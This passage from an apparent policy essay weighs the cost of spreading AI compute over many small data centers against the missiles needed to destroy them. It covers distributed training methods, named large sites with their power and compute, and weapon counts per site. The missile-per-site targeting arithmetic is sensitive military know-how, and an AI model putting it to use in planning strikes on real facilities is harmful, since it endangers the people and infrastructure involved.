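The $14 million figure looks about right for 2026. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that the previous Cushman & Wakefield guide gave an average of $11.7 million, and a 21 percent rise would bring that to about $14.2 million. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates by the investment firm Bernstein that put cooling at about 4 percent of the total cost, including chips, transformers at 5 percent, and generators and turbines at 6 percent.

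A chip costs the same on a giant campus as in a small building beside a substation, and it uses about the same electricity, which is a minor cost anyway. Epoch AI models a large American site at $8.5 million per MW per year, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's working life, and its assumptions imply that electricity accounts for about $0.6 million of that. Adding another site for an attacker to strike therefore mainly adds site overhead, plus the loss of whatever computing the owner gives up by moving its chips apart.

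Most of the $14 million isn't site overhead either, because the owner would need walls, transformers and cooling for the same chips at a large site. The cost of splitting is only what the owner spends beyond that.

### What small sites pay more for

Staff are the clearest fixed cost, because someone has to be on duty at all hours. Filling one post around the clock takes about four employees. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) estimates that a 30 MW site costs from $7.1 million a year to run in Spain to $10.6 million in the United Kingdom, before electricity. One person KPMG interviewed said that a site can grow from 30 to 80 MW with the same staff, which would cut the labor cost per megawatt by more than 60 percent. KPMG itself is more cautious, and says in its summary that staffing per megawatt falls only modestly with size.

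Guards add another fixed cost, because every site needs a minimum number of posts. KPMG finds that a bigger standalone site isn't necessarily cheaper to guard per megawatt, since it has a longer perimeter and more entrances. Buildings on one campus save money by sharing a gatehouse, patrols and a control room, and an owner who splits up the campus loses those savings. Even so, the whole $10.6 million is only about 1.2 percent of the $900 million of hardware that a 30 MW AI site would hold. KPMG studied ordinary cloud sites and expects AI sites to need more specialized staff, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

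Building on one large campus saves less than the size of the new campuses suggests. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* explains that most developers put up a series of similar buildings on one campus, each with its own backup systems. Backup generators commonly supply 3.5 to 4 MW each, so a 30 MW building needs at least eight and a 1,000 MW campus needs up to 290, which is about the same number per megawatt. For now, moving one building to another county therefore loses little of the savings from scale. McKinsey thinks that better design and construction could save 10 to 20 percent of capital spending. If developers learn to capture those savings on large campuses, splitting compute among more sites will become more expensive by comparison.

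Sites smaller than one of these buildings need more spare capacity relative to their load, because spare equipment comes in whole units. Suppose every site keeps one spare 4 MW generator. A 60 MW site needs sixteen generators, whose total capacity is 7 percent more than the load. A 30 MW site needs nine, or 20 percent more, and a 10 MW site needs four, or 60 percent more.

Direct comparisons of large and small sites are hard to find. Epoch AI's modeled cost fell from $10.8 million to $8.5 million per MW per year when it enlarged its hypothetical site from 100 MW to 1,000 MW, but it also changed the type of server and updated other prices. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of a real Chinese campus at about $38 million per MW at every stage from 42 MW upward. Epoch AI probably applied one price to every building, so these figures can't show whether size affects cost.

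Location affects the cost much more than size does. Cushman & Wakefield's prices range from $8.9 million to $23.3 million per MW across the United States and Canada. For a 30 MW site, the difference between the cheapest and the most expensive market is $432 million. A company that moved its chips from one costly campus to ten small sites in Texas might spend less, although it would probably save more by building one large campus there.

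### Waiting for electricity

Small sites may get power sooner. Epoch AI reports that US requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Area Development, a magazine about choosing business locations, says waits of two to four years are common in the main data center markets. Utilities also worry that an AI company might go bankrupt after they build power lines for it, so they may prefer several smaller customers in different places.

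EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, announced in February 2026 that it would work with Nvidia and two other companies to study sites of 5 to 20 MW at or near substations with spare capacity. IEEE Spectrum's *Your Next AI Query May Travel Where the Power Is* (2026) describes a plan to build about 25 of them across five American utilities later in the year. The partners expect to set them up quickly, but that expectation comes from a press release and a pilot plan, not from finished sites.

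Equipment shortages will cancel some of the advantage of small sites, which need more equipment per megawatt. Cushman & Wakefield found waits of 60 to 100 weeks for generators and 68 to 113 weeks for one common kind of transformer. Large campuses can sometimes avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power at first, as Meta and xAI have done with hundreds of megawatts. The big sites that Epoch AI follows have taken between one year and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1,000 MW.

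Epoch AI expects companies to keep choosing the largest sites they can power and to split a cluster only when they run out of better options. Owners know their own costs better than outsiders do, so their preference for giant campuses is some evidence that using more sites is more expensive or more troublesome than published prices suggest.

### Training one model at many sites

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. At each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors, and apply these changes, called gradients. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites must average their gradients before any of them starts the next step, so the links between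 them must carry a set of numbers as large as the model at every step, and every site waits for the slowest.

Epoch AI modeled a training run split among 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The run would use 10,000 MW including cooling, about eight times what the largest data center now draws for its computers, to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each step would take about 4.8 seconds of computation. Sending the gradients through links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, would take 0.19 seconds, and the signals would take another 0.024 seconds to travel the distance. The exchange would thus add less than 5 percent to each step, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The delay would be shorter if the sites did some of the exchange while computing.

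The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, or $18 million per site. That is less than 1 percent of the $90 billion for the buildings, and the servers would cost another $150 billion. The network is cheap by comparison because the cost of digging a trench depends on its length and hardly at all on the value of the chips it connects.

The same plan would not work with small sites. Each site needs two links of 6 petabits per second, and a rack of 72 Nvidia chips has ports for 28.8 terabits per second. Even using every port, a site would need about 420 racks, or about 80 MW including cooling, to fill its links. The smallest site in Epoch AI's plan has 300 MW. A smaller model would need less capacity, but the group says that spreading a run over 1,000 or more sites would require different methods. It sees little advantage in very small data centers, "except perhaps for concealing them".

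Companies have tried splitting training among sites on a smaller scale. Nvidia tested it on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, and Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites GPT-4.5 as a model that OpenAI trained across many sites.

### Low-communication training

Low-communication training reduces the traffic by letting each site work alone for a while. DiLoCo, a method from researchers at Google DeepMind, starts every site with the same copy of the model. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a number of steps, say 24, then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The sites average these changes, use the average and some momentum from earlier rounds to update the shared model, and repeat the process from there.

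Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites finish their local steps with 0.90 and 0.94. They lowered it by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08, so the shared value becomes 0.92 before any momentum is applied. If the sites exchange updates every 24 steps instead of every step, the links between them carry one twenty-fourth as much data.

Later versions fixed two problems. One version divides the model into pieces and exchanges a piece at every step, so the link carries a steady flow instead of a burst. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, which lets sites train without keeping pace with each other. A coordinating program waits briefly, merges whatever updates have arrived, and gives more weight to updates from groups of chips that have processed more data. A group that drops out can rejoin later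 with an up-to-date copy of the model.

In tests with eight groups of chips, models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for the conventional version. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), a blog post about the same work, also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

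Transfer time explains most of a gap that large. At 16 bits per parameter, one full exchange for that model is 192 gigabits, which takes 38 seconds at 5 gigabits per second. Chips that had to wait that long after every few seconds of work would be idle most of the time. Sending a twenty-fourth of the model takes 1.6 seconds, and the chips can keep working during the transfer.

Dividing the chips into more groups can even reduce lost time. Douillard and colleagues simulated very large clusters in which each chip fails about once a year, and calculated the share of cluster time spent on useful training.

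| Independent groups of chips | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

The gain comes from letting the groups work independently, which an owner could also do inside one building, so the table shows no benefit from distance. Distance does matter to an owner worried about strikes. Unlike the cloud services that stopped when Iran disabled a second AWS zone, training in Douillard's tests continued after whole groups of chips dropped out. A run divided evenly among sixteen sites would lose roughly a sixteenth of its original speed for each site destroyed, provided other sites held current copies of the model and the links between them still worked.

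The method may not work as well for the largest models. The biggest model in these tests has 12 billion parameters, and Epoch AI's hypothetical model has 6,000 times as many. Results also depend on careful tuning. In a test with chips of two different speeds, merging as soon as any one group sent an update cut the average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the short wait brought it back to 37.0. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes DiLoCo's merging step as still using a lot of bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow or failed machines. Its alternative lets the sites' copies of the model match only approximately, which keeps the chips busier, but it was tested only up to about a billion parameters.

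The evidence supports an estimated loss of 0 to 5 percent when an owner divides a training run among a few dozen large sites. No good measurement exists for hundreds of small sites training one very large model, where the loss could be much greater.

### Work that divides easily

Once a company has trained a model, it can run copies anywhere, because each site can answer its own users without exchanging data with the others at every step. The 5 to 20 MW sites beside substations are for this kind of work, and their operators plan to shift it between sites as power becomes available. Small experiments fit within one site. Some newer parts of training are also easy to split among sites, such as generating artificial training data or having a model attempt many problems and learn from the results. Epoch AI expects these to take up much of the computing in a 10,000 MW cluster, but left them out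 of the run it used to test its plan, to make the test harder.

Dispersal is cheapest for work that doesn't depend on a single large cluster, which may be most AI work. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers' frontier models. But a rival trying to stop a particular training run would care about the work that is harder to divide.

### How concentrated AI compute is now

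Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

Sites matter more to an attacker than owners do. In September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. By November, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites totaling 15,700 MW, an average of about 160 MW each. The table lists the five largest sites and one of the bigger Chinese sites. It gives computing power as the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, with the same peak performance.

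| Site | IT power | Computing power in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 |

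The top five sites have 28 percent of the electric power at all 99 sites, which would be about an eighth of the world's AI compute if computing power were proportional to electricity. At $44 million per MW, Colossus 2 alone would have cost about $55 billion. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one place has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

These counts understate the number of aim points. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center, and an attacker might have to strike a large campus in several places.

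China has much less AI compute than the United States, but it may be no more concentrated. Google's share of the world total implies that Chinese companies had the equivalent of roughly a million H100s at the end of 2025, about twelve times what Horinger has now. The five big American companies had the equivalent of about 14 million, nine to ten times as much as Colossus 2. The comparison mixes dates, and both totals have grown since, but it suggests that neither country has put more than about a tenth of its AI compute in one place.

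### Low and high estimates of the cost per site

The estimates below are for one new site of 10, 30 or 100 MW, holding chips that the owner would otherwise install on a large campus. At Epoch AI's price, the hardware at these sites would be worth $300 million, $900 million and $3 billion. Running costs cover five years, a typical working life for AI servers.

The low estimate for staff is about $1.2 million a year for engineers alone, from KPMG, plus $1 million for guards. The high estimate is $4 million for a full staff at American wages, plus $1.3 million for guards and $1.9 million for monitoring systems and network operations.

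Each site also needs spare equipment, which both estimates treat as one extra 4 MW unit. The low estimate includes only the unit's power equipment, at $2.9 million per MW. The high estimate includes everything except the chips, at $14 million per MW.

The low estimate for the network assumes 20 kilometers of new fiber to reach an existing line, and the high one uses the $18 million per site from Epoch AI's 23-site plan. The low estimate also assumes that the chips lose no output, as when they run finished models. The high one assumes that they lose 5 percent, which it values at 5 percent of the hardware's price.

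| Added cost of one site | Low, any size | High, 10 MW | High, 30 MW | High, 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, guards and monitoring, five years | $11 million | $36 million | $36 million | $36 million |
| Spare equipment | $12 million | $56 million | $56 million | $56 million |
| Network | $1 million | $18 million | $18 million | $18 million |
| Lost output | $0 | $15 million | $45 million | $150 million |
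| Total | $24 million | $125 million | $155 million | $260 million |

The low total is the same at every site size because it includes only the fixed costs of a site. It equals 8 percent of the hardware's value at a 10 MW site and less than 1 percent at a 100 MW site. The high total's share of the hardware's value falls from 42 percent to 9 percent between the same two sizes.

Lost output is the least certain cost for small sites. If training across hundreds of them were 20 percent slower, the high estimate for 30 MW would rise from $155 million to $290 million. Neither estimate includes air defenses or a new high-voltage line for sites that need them.

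The estimates also assume that the owner has not yet built a data center for the chips. Moving 30 MW of chips out of a finished campus would mean paying the full cost of new buildings, power and cooling, about $420 million, while the old halls stood empty. Epoch AI's model spreads the price of servers over their working life at about 24 percent a year, so leaving 30 MW of hardware idle for one year wastes roughly $216 million. If the chips would otherwise sit in storage that long waiting for electricity, an owner who could put them to use by opening a small site would save money even on the high estimate.

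## A worked calculation for many small clusters

This illustrative model uses a range for site overhead to compare both sides' costs when one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of AI hardware is held at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 sites. Its prices come from public sources, but its probabilities are assumptions.

### The formulas

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the base case |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of sites | 1 to 1,000 |
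| K | Value of all the hardware | $40 billion |
| F | Site overhead for one more site | $15 million to $260 million, depending on its size |
| m | Price of one weapon | $2 million |
| p | Chance that one weapon disables a site | 0.6 |
| d | Confidence the attacker wants | 0.9 |
| w | Weapons needed per site | 3 |
| S | Munitions stock | 300 to 3,000 |

K works out to $40 million per MW, including both buildings and chips. This falls between Epoch AI's $44 million and Bernstein's estimate of $35 million, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

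If weapons succeed or fail independently, a site survives w of them with probability (1 − p) to the power w. An attacker who wants confidence d needs that probability to be no higher than 1 − d, which gives:

w = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − p)

If each missile has a 60 percent chance of destroying its target (p = 0.6) and the attacker wants 90 percent confidence (d = 0.9), the number of missiles needed, w, is 2.5. The attacker therefore fires 3, which gives 93.6 percent confidence. This calculation favors the attacker because it assumes that each missile's chance of success is independent of the others. If the first missile misses because the attacker has the wrong location, the other two will miss as well.

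Three results follow:

- The cost-exchange ratio is F / (w × m).
- The value ratio is (K / N) / (w × m).
- The number of sites that a stock can cover is S / w.

### One gigawatt at four sizes

Striking a large site takes more weapons because it has more buildings. The model assumes that a building holds up to 25 MW and that each building needs its own three weapons, so a 1,000 MW campus has 40 buildings and a 100 MW site has four.

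The 1 MW site is smaller than any site priced so far. If it needs the same staff as a 10 MW site but only 1 MW of spare equipment, its overhead is about $15 million on the low estimate and $70 million on the high one.

| Sites | Size of each | Weapons per site | Attacker's cost per site | Value ratio | Cost-exchange ratio | Weapons to cover every site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 MW | 120 | $240 million | 167 | | 120 |
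| 10 | 100 MW | 12 | $24 million | 167 | 1.0 to 11 | 120 |
| 100 | 10 MW | 3 | $6 million | 67 | 4 to 21 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 | $6 million | 7 | 2.5 to 12 | 3,000 |

Both ratios favor the attacker in almost every case. The one apparent tie, at 100 MW, is misleading because the four buildings at such a site would also have taken 12 weapons to strike on the old campus. Moving them costs the owner between $24 million and $260 million and adds nothing to the attacker's cost. Splitting a campus raises the cost of attacking it only when the new sites are smaller than one of its buildings.

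The MX shelters had a cost-exchange ratio between 0.4 and 0.5. In this calculation, the attacker's weapons are cheaper than in the MX case and the owner's extra sites are much more expensive. The site overhead would have to fall below $6 million for adding a site to cost the owner less than striking it costs the attacker.

Three weapons per building leave about 6 percent of the hardware working on average, which may be too much for an attacker afraid of what a small remainder could do. To be 90 percent confident that nothing survives, an attacker needs 7 weapons for each of the 40 buildings on one campus (280 in total), 8 for each of 100 sites (800), or 10 for each of 1,000 sites (10,000). At 1,000 sites the attack would cost $20 billion, half the value of the hardware, so the value ratio would fall to 2.

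### The break-even size

The value ratio reaches 1 when a site's hardware is worth $6 million, the cost of the three missiles needed to disable it. At $40 million per MW, $6 million buys 0.15 MW, so the owner would have to divide its gigawatt among about 6,700 sites.

A 0.15 MW site holds about one rack of AI servers, which can draw over 100 kilowatts, according to a 2026 article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Bernstein prices a rack of 72 Nvidia chips at $5.9 million, almost exactly the price of the strike. Of that, $3.4 million is computing hardware and $2.5 million is the physical infrastructure around it.

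One rack can run a finished model for some users but is far too small to train a large one. Vogt and Kollars describe training clusters of more than 100,000 chips, or about 1,400 racks. At $15 million per site, overhead for 6,700 sites would also add about $100 billion to hardware worth $40 billion.

The price of the hardware barely changes the result. Nvidia has put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, a figure Bernstein thinks anticipates future chips. Epoch AI puts it closer to $30 billion when the gigawatt includes power for cooling and other overheads. Across that range, the break-even size is between 0.1 and 0.2 MW. If each new generation of chips costs more per megawatt, the break-even size will keep shrinking.

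This is why Midgetman's logic, which relied on counting warheads, works poorly when applied to dollars. In dollars, a Midgetman in a silo would have had a value ratio between 3 and 5, and the owner would need sites as small as 0.45 to 0.75 MW to match even that poor figure.

An attacker short of missiles might care more about how many it uses than about their price. Small sites do better by that measure, because three missiles can disable 25 MW on a large campus but only 1 MW at the smallest sites in the table.

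### When the attacker runs out of weapons

The threshold effect may therefore return because the attacker's munitions stock is limited. The next table gives the share of the gigawatt that survives if the attacker spreads all its weapons evenly and can't check the results between rounds.

| Sites | 300 weapons | 1,000 weapons | 3,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 10 (40 buildings) | 0.1% | almost none | almost none |
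| 100 | 6% | almost none | almost none |
| 300 | 40% | 5% | almost none |
| 1,000 | 82% | 40% | 6% |

Against 300 weapons, going from 1 site to 100 saves only about 6 percent of the hardware, and going from 100 to 1,000 saves another 76 percent of the total. Against 3,000 weapons, the owner pays for 1,000 sites and still loses 94 percent of the hardware. An attacker who checked the damage after each round and fired only at the surviving sites would need about 1,560 weapons, instead of 3,000, to destroy the same share.

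The owner would pay between $13 billion and $58 billion more for 1,000 sites than for 100. The attacker could undo the gain by spending $5.4 billion on 2,700 more weapons. The owner's advantage lasts only until the attacker's factories produce those weapons.

At the Navy's past rate of purchase, buying 2,700 missiles would take 31 years. John (2026), in *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran*, reports that the Navy bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year for a decade and then fired more than 1,000 at Iran, about 12 years' worth of purchases. The Pentagon's planned expansion would cut the 31 years to a few, and cheaper missiles may shorten the time further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's 5-Year Plan* describes a plan to buy nearly 28,000 low-cost cruise missiles for $12 billion. If these worked as well as the model's weapons, they could cover more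 than 9,000 sites.

Planners would also need the same weapons for other targets. A war with China could mean a target list ten times as large, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions*. If planners could spare only a tenth of a 3,000-missile stock for AI compute, they could cover 100 sites instead of 1,000.

A shortage of interceptors may also stop an attack. Interceptors protect the attacker's own forces and allies from retaliation, so a state can be less ready to attack than its number of strike missiles suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) reports that a lack of interceptors persuaded President Trump in July to call off a major attack on Iran. Stocks also vary a great deal by type. Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) found in November that some American inventories were in good shape and a few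 were critically short.

### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one assumption at a time for a 10 MW site with $400 million of hardware. For the defended and hardened sites, the cost-exchange ratio includes the price of the protection.

| Assumption | Weapons needed | Attacker's cost | Value ratio | Break-even size | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 3 | $6 million | 67 | 0.15 MW | 4 to 21 |
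| Missile costs $3.8 million | 3 | $11.5 million | 35 | 0.29 MW | 2 to 11 |
| Missile costs $430,000 | 3 | $1.3 million | 311 | 0.03 MW | 19 to 97 |
| $35,000 drones, each with a 5% chance | 45 | $1.6 million | 254 | 0.04 MW | 15 to 79 |
| Interceptors stop 90% of weapons | 38 | $76 million | 5 | 1.9 MW | 2.3 to 3.6 |
| Hardening cuts p from 0.6 to 0.2 | 11 | $22 million | 18 | 0.55 MW | 2.5 to 7 |

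**Weapon prices.** The $3.8 million missile is a Tomahawk. Its price is calculated from *U.S. Navy Requests Major Strike Weapons Package in Budget Request* (Naval News, 2026), which reports a request for 785 Tomahawks at $3.0 billion. CSIS gives a much lower price of $2.6 million. For the extended-range JASSM, Air & Space Forces Magazine gives $1.5 million, well below CSIS's price. Even weapons much faster than cruise missiles may cost about as much as the base case assumes. *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency* (Liang, 2026) reports an Army plan to buy 4,500 intermediate-range hypersonic missiles for $10.1 billion, or $2.2 million each.

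The break-even size stays at or below 0.3 MW at all of these prices. The attacker's stock of drones matters more than their price. If each drone has a 5 percent chance of disabling a site, the attacker needs 45 per site, or 45,000 for 1,000 sites. A state that can build tens of thousands of drones a year might manage that, but one that launches a few thousand in a war could not.

**Active defense.** Interceptors change the value ratio more than anything else in the table, but only if they stop nine in ten weapons. The owner must fire at all 38 missiles, which costs $148 million at one $3.9 million Patriot interceptor per missile. Defending 100 sites this way would take 3,800 interceptors, more than the American stock before the Iran war.

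The table uses $30 million as the cost of hardening a 10 MW building, which is the price Walton and Shugart give for a bomber shelter. This figure is a placeholder, since nobody has published a price for hardening a data center to a given standard. On that assumption, hardening one site costs the owner $30 million and makes the attacker spend $16 million on eight more missiles, a ratio of about 1.9. Adding another 10 MW site costs the owner at least $24 million and the attacker $6 million, a ratio of at least 4. Hardening existing buildings is therefore more cost-effective than adding sites, although the attacker still pays less than the owner.

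If the attacker can't tell which places hold chips, as with the MX shelters, the value ratio reaches 1 at about 6,700 places, whether all of them hold chips or most are empty. Adding decoys to reach that number could be much cheaper than dividing the chips.

Cooling equipment makes large sites hard to fake. Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from its chillers and cooling towers, which it finds hard to hide, and a convincing decoy might need real chillers. Bernstein's cost shares imply $1.4 million per MW for cooling, so chillers for a fake 10 MW site would cost $14 million, more than twice the $6 million cost of attacking it. Chillers for a fake 1 MW site would cost only $1.4 million, and the attacker would still waste $6 million on it. An owner with 1,000 real sites of 1 MW could buy chillers for 5,700 decoys for about $8 billion. This leaves out land, walls and whatever else a decoy needs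 to look occupied, and the scheme would fail if one employee or contractor told the attacker which sites were real.

Sites that share a power source count as fewer aim points, because a single failure can stop them all. Vogt and Kollars note that data centers rely on local power, water and data lines. If 100 sites of 10 MW share power supplies in groups of ten and have no long-lasting backup, the owner has 10 aim points instead of 100.

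An outage costs much less than destruction because the chips survive. At Epoch AI's yearly cost of $8.5 million per MW, a group of ten sites idle for a month wastes about $71 million, compared with $4 billion if the hardware were lost. If the chips wore out or became obsolete in three years, the yearly cost would rise to $13 million per MW and the waste to about $108 million. To make the sites truly independent, an owner would have to pay for long-lasting backup power at each one, which the low estimate of site overhead leaves out.

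### Checking the result against models of defense

The calculation assumes that all sites are identical and that the attacker targets all of them. Economists and political scientists have studied the harder problem in which an attacker sees how a defender has spent its money and then chooses a target. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, begins with independent sites, where protecting one has no effect on the others. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, solves the general version. The defender should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. If several targets are then equally good for the attacker, the attacker strikes the one that hurts the defender least.

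*A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (Azim and Abdallah, 2024) gives a two-site version that can be worked by hand. The defender has a budget R and spends r on one site and the rest on the other. The defender loses 1 if the first site is destroyed and A if the second is. An attack on a site succeeds with probability e^(−x), where x is the spending there. The defender's best choice is r = (R − ln A) / 2, which makes the expected loss from an attack the same at both sites.

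Suppose the defender has a budget of 2 and the second site is worth twice as much as the first. The defender spends 0.65 on the first site and 1.35 on the second. An attack then succeeds 52 percent of the time at the first site and 26 percent at the second, so the expected loss is 0.52 times the first site's value whichever site is attacked.

If the sites are equally valuable, the formula divides the budget equally, which supports the model's even split. The model is weaker when sites are unequal. Suppose an owner keeps 500 MW on one campus and divides the other 500 MW among 50 sites. Three missiles disable 25 MW if fired at the campus but only 10 MW if fired at a small site, so an attacker with 60 missiles would use them all on the campus. Dividing the small sites further would not change how much those 60 missiles disable. An owner who disperses compute for protection should therefore start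 by dividing its largest campus.

The next table uses Azim and Abdallah's formula, extended to any number of equal sites. It assumes a budget of 5, which is enough to give an attack on a single site less than a 1 percent chance of success.

| Sites | Chance that an attack on one site succeeds | Expected loss from one attack, as a share of all hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 8% | 4% |
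| 5 | 37% | 7% |
| 10 | 61% | 6% |
| 100 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 0.1% |

Having a few sites is worse for the owner than having one or very many, because dividing the budget weakens every site before the sites are small enough to be poor targets. The owner needs more than about 140 sites to do better than one well-defended campus. With a budget below about 1.4, splitting helps from the start. The comparison of missile defenses for two large sites and many small ones gave a similar result under different assumptions, which is reassuring.

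Powell's framework and this extension don't fit a state with thousands of missiles very well, because both describe an attacker, such as a terrorist group, who strikes one place. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) makes the same assumption, and its result depends heavily on it. If one of N equal sites will be attacked and the defender can't tell which, each has a 1 in N chance of attack, so as N grows it stops being worthwhile to defend any of them.

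In the model, splitting the same compute among ten times as many sites cuts the benefit of protecting each one by a factor of 100. With 100 sites of 10 MW, a measure that halves the chance of losing a site saves at most 1 percent of $200 million, or $2 million per site, which is less than the price of one Patriot interceptor. With 10 sites of 100 MW, the same measure saves 10 percent of $2 billion, or $200 million per site. If an attacker could strike all 100 sites, the argument would reverse, because every site would then need protection.

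Bier also finds that separate owners tend to spend too much on defense, because each one shifts some of the risk to the others. If Amazon hardened its sites and Microsoft did not, an attacker that cared only about American computing power could strike Microsoft's instead. Some of Amazon's gain would then be Microsoft's loss, so a cost-exchange ratio calculated for Amazon alone would overstate the benefit to the country. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, examines another dilemma, in which a defender knows which of its sites are weak but may reveal them by spending more to protect them.

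In the models, dispersal instead hurts an owner who needs every site. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) analyzes a "weakest-link" contest, in which the defender wins only by holding every place. The attacker's relative strength is its resources times the number of places, divided by the defender's resources. With ten places, an attacker with a tenth of the defender's resources is as strong as the defender. Each added site would therefore make a conventional training run easier to stop if the run needed all of its sites. Low-communication training avoids this problem only if the surviving sites can continue without the lost ones.

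When there are too many targets to defend, Bier suggests raising the attacker's opportunity cost, meaning whatever it gives up by attacking, including the damage it expects from retaliation. The model adds this cost to the price of the weapons. The value ratio at a 10 MW site would fall to 1 only if each strike cost the attacker another $394 million, about 66 times what it spends on missiles. For an attack on all 100 sites, the extra cost would be $39 billion, less than the cost of a war with a major power.

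## What strategists say a dollar ratio leaves out

A price comparison leaves out a great deal, including war with a major power, which has no market price. Strategists disagree about how much weight to give such a comparison. Their longest argument on the subject is about missile defense and began with Paul Nitze.

### Nitze's test and his reasons for it

In 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on stopping ballistic missiles, including from space. On February 20, 1985, Nitze told an audience in Philadelphia that the United States would deploy such defenses only if they worked, could survive an attack, and were cost effective at the margin. The last condition meant that extra defense had to cost so little that the Soviet Union would gain nothing by adding missiles to overcome it, which required a cost-exchange ratio below 1.

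Nitze justified the test by saying that a defense that failed it would encourage the Soviet Union to build more missiles, and the Soviets were already saying they would have to. A week after the speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam dictated a note, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, in which he called this the central problem for American negotiators. Reagan wanted both SDI and deep cuts in missiles, which the Soviets argued were incompatible. If each added missile cost more than the defense against it, the Soviets would have less reason to build more.

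Reagan adopted the test in a May 1985 directive. The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) describes it as "much more than an economic argument", because some defenses tempt an adversary to try to overwhelm them and others discourage it.

Some of Nitze's contemporaries suspected another motive for the criteria. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defense, said they were meant to kill SDI. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, General William Burns replied that they were meant to prevent only an early, imprudent deployment. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), thinks Nitze wanted to put arms cuts ahead of missile defense, using a rule so sensible that hawks could not oppose it. Nitze later wrote that American technology could not yet meet the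 criteria but that a breakthrough might give negotiators leverage.

Fixed costs soon complicated the test. In early 1987 the Pentagon proposed a first deployment of 210 satellites with ten interceptors each and up to 1,000 interceptors on the ground, for $32 billion to $60 billion. That averages $10 million to $19 million per interceptor, but much of the money would have gone to sensors and development, so one more interceptor would have cost less. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger feared that critics would use the test to defeat any first deployment. Tobey and Steiner, in *Memorandum From William Tobey and Steven Steiner of the National Security Council*, thought the worry legitimate but wanted to keep the test, because dropping it would expose SDI to the charge that it encouraged a Soviet buildup. As a compromise, they suggested deleting specific cost comparisons from policy guidance.

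Weinberger's complaint also applies to compute sites because of the threshold effect. An owner who judged a dispersal program by its first few sites would reject it even if the full program were worth buying.

### The claim that technology had reversed the ratio

In July 1985 Francis Hoeber, a defense consultant, argued in the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* that the cost ratio between defense and offense was no longer a sound reason to oppose the Strategic Defense Initiative. He reasoned that defenses depended heavily on computers, sensors and communications, which were getting cheaper every year, while missiles were a mature technology with little left to gain.

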